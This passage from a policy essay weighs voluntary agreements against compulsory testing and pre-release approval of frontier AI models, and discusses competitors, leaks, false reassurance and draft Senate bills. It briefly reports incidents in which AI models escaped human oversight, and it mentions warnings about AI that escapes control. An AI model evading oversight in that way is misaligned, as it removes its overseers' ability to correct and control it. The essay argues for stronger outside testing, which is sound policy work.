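The usual objection to a condition for delay is that it helps competitors. When Trump cancelled the signing in May, he said of the United States' lead over China and others, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way", according to Fortune (2026). If testing runs alongside a company's own launch preparations, most of it adds no delay, and a cap like Larch's 14 days limits the rest. But a rival that never signed would face no delay, so the condition works best if all the leading companies accept it together. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could agree on the condition at those meetings.

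Leaks are a more serious worry. A list of working attacks or a copy of a model without its safeguards would be valuable to criminals. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Testers could publish the number and severity of findings at release and the details only after a successful retest. Neither measure removes the risk that someone steals the model from the testers, which is a drawback of deeper access.

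Companies may also refuse demanding terms. Meta signed the Accord, which creates no legal duties, but declined to sign the EU's code, and it has not announced an agreement with CAISI. It had other complaints about the EU's code, so stricter terms may not be why it declined. Still, negotiators would do well to start with the baseline, the written replies and the retests, which require few resources and don't threaten a launch. Governments can also make the terms a condition of their contracts. WilmerHale expects that voluntary terms may well become part of procurement standards.

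Tests can also give false reassurance. Dexia passed a stress test shortly before its rescue, and outside testers missed the gap in Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers reported. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that advanced AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. The best response is for testers to publish what they tried, how long they spent and what they could not examine, without a pass or fail verdict. A company may still advertise the model as "government tested".

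### Compulsory testing and compulsory approval

Campaigners for binding rules argue that voluntary agreements go only as far as companies allow. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for enforceable government standards and mandatory independent audits. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, officials might enforce California's law only against fairly egregious violations.

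Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue for approval before release. Governments usually act after a disaster, as when the United States created its aviation regulator after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher argue that acting afterwards may be too late with AI that escapes control. They suggest borrowing from the way regulators certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear plants, and think courts would probably accept such a system for AI.

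But they also say the main weakness of an approval system is that Congress would have to pass a new law, and ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI, so a rule could be out of date by the time it took effect. The system would also carry the same risk of favouritism as the present framework unless its criteria were public, and companies might become less candid with testers.

Supporters of a voluntary system say that it adapts quickly and has already won companies' cooperation. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord suggests that companies will accept outside auditors in principle, but it does not show that they would keep an auditor who recommended a costly delay.

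Congress was considering options between the two in autumn 2026. Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

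A law could make testing compulsory without making approval compulsory, though these debates often treat the two as one question. It could require every large developer to admit testers, file a baseline, answer each finding and allow retests, while leaving the release decision with the company. This would cover companies that decline to sign an agreement, and it would require much less work from a slow regulator than licensing every model. Only blocking power would stop a company from answering every finding and releasing a dangerous model anyway. If that power were limited to stated findings and had a time limit, it would be easier to defend than the improvised export controls of June.
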